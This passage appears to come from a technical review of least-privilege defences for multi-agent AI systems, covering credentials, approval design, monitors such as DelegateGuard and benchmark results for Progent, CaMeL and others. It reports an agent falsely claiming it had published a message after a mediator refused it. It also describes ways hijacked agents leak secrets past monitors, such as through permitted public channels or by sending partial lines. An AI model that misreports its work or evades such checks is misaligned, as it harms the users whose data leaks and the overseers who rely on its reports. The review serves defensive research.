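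In a company with hundreds of agents, nearly everything might be connected. Parisel therefore ignores connections that score below a chosen threshold. The score depends on how far apart two actions are in the organisation:

$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

$D$ is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. $F$ rises from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's example, two sensitive actions score about 0.22 if they are in Finance and Engineering, which both belong to the Operations division, and 0.875 if they are in different divisions. A connection's score is the highest among the relevant pairs of actions.

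This filter would be a mistake on the laptop, where everything is close together. It measures distance but not severity, so the distance between reading a file and overwriting it is zero. A small team should keep every connection in the calculation.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the shell

The calculation is a reason to separate the agents that read strangers' text from those that run code, and to restrict what passes between them. Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent that has read untrusted content should lose its right to make changes until it is authorised again. Trail of Bits advises that a system with access to untrusted data should have no means of sending data out, and that powerful agents should validate what they receive from weaker ones.

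The developer's team has a separate web reader, but free text still travels through the shared notes. The web reader could instead fill in a form with the report's number, the affected function and the type of fault, and an ordinary program could reject anything that didn't fit. That would leave very little room for hidden instructions, but it would also lose the explanation that makes many bug reports useful.

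Trail of Bits suggests attaching a source record to each input and adding to that record as the input moves through the team. The coordinating software could then refuse a shell command that came from a web page. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the team from fixing bugs, because every fix starts with a web page. A more practical rule would let such commands run only on an isolated copy of the project with no keys and no open network connection.

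The developer might also replace the coder's shell with a program that only runs the tests. No agent would then hold privilege 7, and the web reader's reach would fall to seven. But the coder can edit the project, including its tests, so it could still run code by putting it in a test. The smaller number would therefore overstate the improvement, and the tests would still need isolation.

Sometimes it is best to use fewer agents. Trail of Bits recommends asking first whether a task needs a multi-agent system at all. An ordinary script could replace the mailer agent and email the morning summary to a fixed list of colleagues without a model deciding anything. Someone would still have to check the summary for harmful links.

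### Standing credentials and editable policies

A standing credential stays valid whether or not a task needs it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents automatically inherit such authority from their surroundings. In one scenario, a company's agent uses the company's login, so an employee can ask it for documents they have no permission to open, without exploiting any software flaw.

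Shared connections have the same effect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that logs in to an MCP server can use every tool on it, with no separate check for each one. Anyone who takes over the server gets the combined permissions of all its tools, so the developer should avoid putting the email and code-hosting tools behind one login.

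The alternative is to issue a credential only when an action requires it. The agent still needs a first credential to request others, and that one could easily become the new master key. Surapani and colleagues solve this by letting the first credential prove only which program is asking. The authority to act comes separately, after a check of the user, the policy and the requested action. The July 2026 revision of MCP supports part of this approach by letting an agent start with narrow permissions and ask for more when an operation requires them. For sensitive operations, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a token that expires after a single call. It also advises against giving an agent any credential that can delete or alter backups, so that recovery remains possible if all other safeguards fail.

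None of these limits will last if the agents can edit them. Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed 11 real attacks on agents. One let an attacker run arbitrary commands through the coding agent Amp, and they class it as a failure of tamper resistance. Like the agents' settings, the grants, role lists and templates should be stored where no agent can change them.

An agent can also gain new powers without any change to its policy. If a calendar server adds an email function, every agent with access to the whole server can now send email. Surapani and colleagues want a new tool or a changed tool description to trigger a fresh review, just as an added permission would.

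### Who approves new privileges

The coder will sometimes need something its template doesn't include, such as a package from an unfamiliar source. A person should decide whether to allow it, because an agent that could approve privileges would be an obvious target. Parisel identifies a particular danger when one agent both approves another's access and takes information from it. If the orchestrator could approve the coder's requests, a hijacked coder would only need to give it a convincing reason.

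People are unreliable approvers too, especially if the system asks them too often. Suppose forty bug reports arrive overnight and the coder asks permission for three commands per fix. The developer would face 120 requests before the summary went out, and by the thirtieth would probably be clicking without reading. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead people to approve mechanically and to choose broad settings that remember their answer. Asking too rarely is also risky, since the request may arrive when an irreversible step is ready to go. They consider the right balance an open research question. Christodorescu and colleagues list the human user as a weak link in two of the 11 attacks they reviewed.

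The wording of the request also matters, because a bare "allow this action?" doesn't show what the person is agreeing to. Surapani and colleagues would show the operation, its destination and arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that led to the request. In the calendar example, the user would see that the idea of emailing salary details came from an invitation, which makes the right answer fairly obvious. The user could then confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow it.

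Most actions shouldn't need a person's approval. Surapani and colleagues log low-risk reads but let them proceed, check medium-risk operations automatically, and require human approval for actions such as payments, deletions, outside messages and permission changes. For the developer, the templates would cover the routine work, leaving a few decisions such as whether to accept the unfamiliar package and whether to publish the finished fix.

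*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) allows for the mistakes that even careful approvers make. It trusts the component that issues credentials but treats the planning agent, its subagents and their tool servers as potentially hostile. Each agent has a ceiling that its authority can't exceed. The issuer also keeps a budget that limits how much extra authority an agent can hold over any period, however the agent behaves. A hijacked coding agent that kept asking for new privileges would eventually exhaust its budget, even if the developer approved every request. An uncompromised agent working on unusually difficult bugs might also exhaust its budget and have to wait.

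## How much limiting privileges protects, and where it fails

Popular agent frameworks provide very little of this protection by default. Dantuluri and Sundi compared three frameworks and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) against their four adversaries: the confused deputy, the token thief, privilege escalation by injection, and the compromised subagent.

| System and version | How they assessed it | Adversaries its defaults stop |
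|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected its code | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected its code | None |
| MCP authorisation rules, July 2026 | Read the specification | The token thief, in part |

In the LangGraph test, a script made the calls a hijacked model might make, and the framework carried them out, so the result doesn't depend on how easily an attacker could fool a particular model. MCP does better against the attacker who steals a token because each token works on only one server. MCP's row is the least certain because the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether it partly covers key rotation, revocation and audit records.

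None of the three frameworks is presented as controlling authorisation, so developers have to add those controls themselves. Login checks are often missing too. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any login. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting access, and found at least one flaw in each.

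### Tests of delegated authority

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that every tool call must pass through. It gives each agent a signed token for its own subtask and blocks any call the token doesn't cover. They invented an environment with 8,100 possible actions and generated 2,000 random cases in which an attacker controls a subagent. The subagent could carry out all 8,100 actions when the agents shared one broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

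Both numbers follow largely from the design. The shared credential covers everything by definition, and the broker permits only the actions in the subtask. In an environment of 81,000 actions, the reduction would look ten times as large, although the subagent would have the same power. Dantuluri and Sundi accept this, and consider it more important that the remaining reach doesn't grow with the environment. Their count also leaves out what the subagent can get other agents to do. On the developer's laptop, including this raises the web reader's reach from two privileges to eight.

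The test shows that the code enforces its own rules. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. As the authors expected, a stolen token worked only when the thief could also impersonate the agent it belonged to. But the test didn't include a model, and the authors have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks. Their employer also sells a product of this kind. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the broker has not been released.

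Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard, their monitor for delegated permissions, with two small open models. They combined five office tasks, three places where hostile text could appear and three kinds of violation to make 45 attacked cases. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals. Any correct version of the monitor would have blocked them, because each violation broke a rule that the monitor checks directly.

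A more demanding test consisted of 90 runs with Qwen, half of them attacked. The agents exchanged messages over several turns, learned when the monitor had refused something, and could try again. In one run, the model repeated the forbidden transmission. Without limits, 38 of the 45 attacked runs (84.4%) leaked data. With DelegateGuard, 9 did (20%), and all 45 runs without an attack finished their task.

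A much simpler defence, a fixed list of permitted destinations, also reduced leakage to 0.20 in a separate test with scripted agents. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, blocking all of them while the list allowed them. In five, a worker tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. A developer who never cancels tasks and whose agents each handle one kind of data would gain little from using DelegateGuard instead of the list.

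The monitor's protection also depends on the grant being correct. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Several other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to transmit, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks instead. Someone would notice those mistakes quickly, but the extra address would cause no trouble until an attacker used it.

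### Leaks through a permitted channel

All nine leaks that DelegateGuard let through came from one task, a code review in which the worker had to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks.

Let $x$ stand for everything the monitor considers: who is acting, for what purpose, with what operation, on data with what labels, to which destination, and under which chain of grants. Let $m$ be the message itself. The monitor ignores the content and length of $m$, so its decision has the form

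$$f(x, m) = g(x)$$

Suppose $g(x)$ is "allow" for a harmless comment $m_0$. If a hijacked worker replaces the comment with a secret, $m_1$, without changing $x$, the decision is still "allow". The secret is sent, and anyone who can read the destination can read it.

Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't help unless it closes the channel through which data leaks, and the task needs that channel. When Tran-Truong and colleagues tested three more tasks with publicly visible destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data, but none did when they treated every permitted destination as internal.

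The proof requires $x$ to stay the same, and $x$ includes the data's labels. A monitor that reliably tracked which data went into a message could therefore still block a secret whose label the channel didn't allow. In the adversarial tests, however, the agents labeled their own outgoing data and could omit labels. Even perfect labels would not have protected the code review, because a legitimate comment about a confidential flaw carries the same label as the flaw's full details.

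The proposition also assumes that the agent already has the secret. Suppose the developer lets the coder answer bug reports on the project's public website. A monitor that checks only the destination would let the coder post a cloud key there. Limiting what the coder can read protects against this leak, because the coder can't post a key it has never been able to read.

Checking message content as well as limiting privileges can stop leaks, but it can also block legitimate work. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried an output monitor that blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending confidential data to the right people.

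In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) found the same conflict in a working system. A coding agent sometimes had to upload a report to an approved service, and hostile text contained instructions to include a secret. A guard checked each proposed call, and the sandbox blocked network access. A mediator outside the sandbox could send approved requests for the agent.

| Arrangement | Attacked runs with harm, out of 36 | Ordinary runs completed, out of 24 |
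|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 | 24 |
| Guard only | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a check for copied secrets | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox stopped all the harm, but it also blocked every upload, and uploads were half of the ordinary work. The mediator allowed uploads again but let four harmful runs through. Two leaks still got past the content check, which looked for whole lines copied from secret files, because the agent sent only part of a line each time. Proposition 1 predicts this pattern, but the rates mean little outside the experiment because the numbers are small and come from one model on tasks the researchers wrote.

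Content checks work better when the legitimate message is predictable. In a follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa restricted the mediator to sending one fixed public message. The first version of this check blocked both attacks but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break differently. A version that tolerated such differences blocked both attacks and let both uploads through. After each of the first version's four refusals, the agent reported that it had published the message. An orchestrator that relied on such a report would record unfinished work as done, so it should take the result from the mediator.

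A monitor that ignores volume also can't distinguish one lookup from a thousand. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and identified two main unresolved gaps, limits on combined actions and enforcement while the agent is running.

### How well software can predict permissions

Noyan tested task-based permissions on 100 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. The comparison was an agent that always holds all 15 of the company's permissions. Noyan weighted each permission by risk, giving the four most dangerous 3 points each, the next eight 2 points and the last three 1 point. The total is

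$$4 \times 3 + 8 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 31$$

and the share of exposure that a system removes is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\text{points still granted}}{31}$$

Limiting each department to the permissions its role might ever need cut exposure by 27.9%, to an average of 22.35 points. Adding the classifier, which predicts what each task needs, brought the total reduction to 84.4%, leaving an average of 4.85 points.

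This measure counts every lost permission as a gain, even one the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier alone left 21% of tasks without a needed permission, and the classifier and role limits together left 23%. Adding the role limits to the classifier raised the score only from 84.2% to 84.4%, by taking needed permissions away from two tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and no tested setting achieved that.

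Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, made the opposite tradeoff. It withheld needed permissions in only 11% of tasks but granted unneeded ones in 42%, compared with 23% for Noyan's classifier at a comparable setting. Noyan prefers the stricter classifier because a missing permission gives an attacker nothing. However, the classifier's users would have to approve or repair about one task in five.

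Every description in the test was honest, so the results don't show how much the classifier would over-grant if a description were poisoned. Noyan plans to test that. The developer could poison a description by accident, by pasting a hostile bug report into the morning's request. The classifier would then predict permissions from text that includes the report. The role limits would matter more in that case because they don't depend on the description.

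Rules against dangerous combinations add some protection when the classifier fails. They removed another 11.5 to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments and nothing in the other three. When applied before the task began, they also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in the departments they affected.

### Whether task-level limits are practical

Noyan argues that agents are the first workers for whom organisations can enforce limits on each task, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. Kanchi writes that least privilege for each task is "not achievable at scale", since no organisation reissues its access policies for every ticket.

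Kanchi and Noyan make different assumptions about who sets the limits. Kanchi assumes that administrators change permissions slowly and that agents share infrastructure and need broad access to it. Kanchi explicitly excludes agents that already run in a tight sandbox for each task. Noyan replaces the administrator with a classifier. This requires an honest and complete description at the start, a trustworthy classifier, services that can issue each permission separately, and a list of permissions fine enough to separate safe uses from dangerous ones. Noyan found that the company's 15 permissions were often too coarse, because a single permission to read the database covered both harmless and sensitive records.

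Kanchi's own defence test weakens the broader version of the claim. The monitor left the agents' wide permissions in place but enforced their assignments. It blocked every action aimed at another agent's incident, although it couldn't stop an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident. A refused call constrains an agent equally whether the refusal is based on its permissions or its assignment. But the monitor had a complete and correct record of which agent owned which incident. A company would have to update such a record as assignments changed every hour, and Kanchi did not test changing or disputed ownership.

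Neither Kanchi nor Noyan has evidence from a large organisation. Kanchi offers no measurements for the claim about scale, and Noyan's classifier missed its target on a small synthetic organisation. Task-level limits seem practical where tasks are few and predictable, as they are for the developer's four agents, but seem unproven where people keep inventing new tasks.

### Outside tests of Progent and other defences

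The designers of a defence tend to test it on tasks that suit it. Progent is a useful case because two outside groups have also tested it. In *Progent* (2025), a language model writes rules for each task about which tools the agent may use and how, and updates them as results come in. Its designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. According to Singh and Srinivasa, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

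*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can plan nearly all of AgentDojo's tasks before it starts. The paper introduces 60 tasks that an agent can't plan in advance, and each requires it to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. With GPT-4o, Progent still cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53% to 7%. Li and colleagues found that Progent's rules became inaccurate when there were many tools, and the errors accumulated until almost every useful tool was blocked. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, but the agent completed none of the tasks.

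These figures probably overstate how much limiting privileges hinders agents in practice. The researchers told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so nobody could restore a tool that the rules had wrongly removed. The models are also old. Li and colleagues had developed a competing defence, DRIFT, with which GPT-4o completed 30% of the tasks, so they stood to benefit from a benchmark on which earlier systems did badly.

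*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether each defence would allow calls that a task doesn't need. Attack tests miss this because they record a success for the defence whenever the model ignores a hostile instruction, even if the defence would have allowed the harmful call. *Ajar* uses 10,471 tests generated from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and weights the unneeded calls from 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible act that affects other people or moves money.

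The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 5 writes the rules or judges the calls. A defence admits an attack if it would allow every call the attack needs, whether or not the attack would fool the agent.

| Defence | Weighted share of unneeded calls allowed | Attacks admitted | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
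| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | None |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |
| A list of permitted tool names | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not tested |

Auto mode, the only commercial product tested, uses a model to approve or block each call so that Claude Code doesn't have to ask the user. It left about three times as much unneeded access open as the others, and not much less than a plain list of tool names that ignores how the agent uses each tool. The comparison is imperfect because Sharma and colleagues could score Auto mode only on calls that Claude Code agreed to make. The differences among the first four defences are too small to rank them, but their costs differ widely. Sharma also helped to build AC4A, which was the most expensive, so the test doesn't appear to favour it.

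Progent didn't lower the score in Sharma and colleagues' test, but it lowered the score by 47 points in *AgentDyn*. The *AgentDyn* tasks are longer and involve more tools, and a newer model wrote the rules in Sharma and colleagues' test, so we can't tell from these two results how much each difference contributed. Running Progent on the *AgentDyn* tasks with a current model would help to separate them.

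Another risk of Progent's updates, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), is that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the model to loosen the rules. A handwritten template doesn't have this weakness.

### Mandatory access control and operating-system limits

Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets rules that the programs it governs can't change. According to *Aegis OS* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI already use the version built into the macOS kernel to confine commands on Macs.

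*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* extends the idea to the agents themselves with SEAgent, a system that labels every agent, tool and database, tracks how information moves among them, and applies fixed rules to the paths it finds. In tests, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. Agents under IsolateGPT, a rival system that isolates each tool, completed up to 34% fewer. SEAgent's designers assume that tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them to, so they exclude tampered plug-ins and agents that overstep for their own goals. The designers also ran the tests themselves, and Progent's results looked similarly good before outsiders tried harder tasks.

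The best outside evidence on operating-system limits is about how much they hinder agents' work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full control of the machine and then under a strict policy based on common company restrictions. The policy allowed connections only to approved addresses, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they found out when commands failed.

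Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5). The cost per task rose by 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 167% for Grok 4.5, which kept its success rate high by spending far more. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or gave a wrong answer rather than stopping early to report that a restriction was blocking it.

Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks required something the policy prohibited, which could account for up to 8 percentage points of the drop in an agent's success rate. For GPT-5.6 Luna, most of the drop came from removing administrator rights, which alone lowered its success rate from 72% to 57%. The full policy lowered it to 54%. The benchmark's tasks were designed for agents with full control, which ordinary work on a software library seldom needs.

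Davidovich and colleagues also applied the same policy to every task. A developer who wrote limits for one job would block fewer necessary actions, and could tell the coder what the limits were so that it didn't waste time on commands that would fail. The study included no attacks, so it measures how much the restrictions hinder the coder's work but not what they prevent.

### Delay

Fixed rules take almost no time to check. DelegateGuard needs one or two millionths of a second per decision, and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker needs about 2.6 millionths. The model behind an agent usually takes from a fraction of a second to several seconds to choose an action. Confining a program through the operating system can also add little delay. *Sandlock* (2026) reports adding about 5 thousandths of a second to a program's startup.

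Using another model as a judge is much slower. The judge in Kanchi's defence test took a median of 0.82 seconds per call and handled up to 30 calls in an episode, which could add about 25 seconds. That hardly matters for a team of agents running unattended, but it would be irritating in a coding session where someone is waiting for each step.
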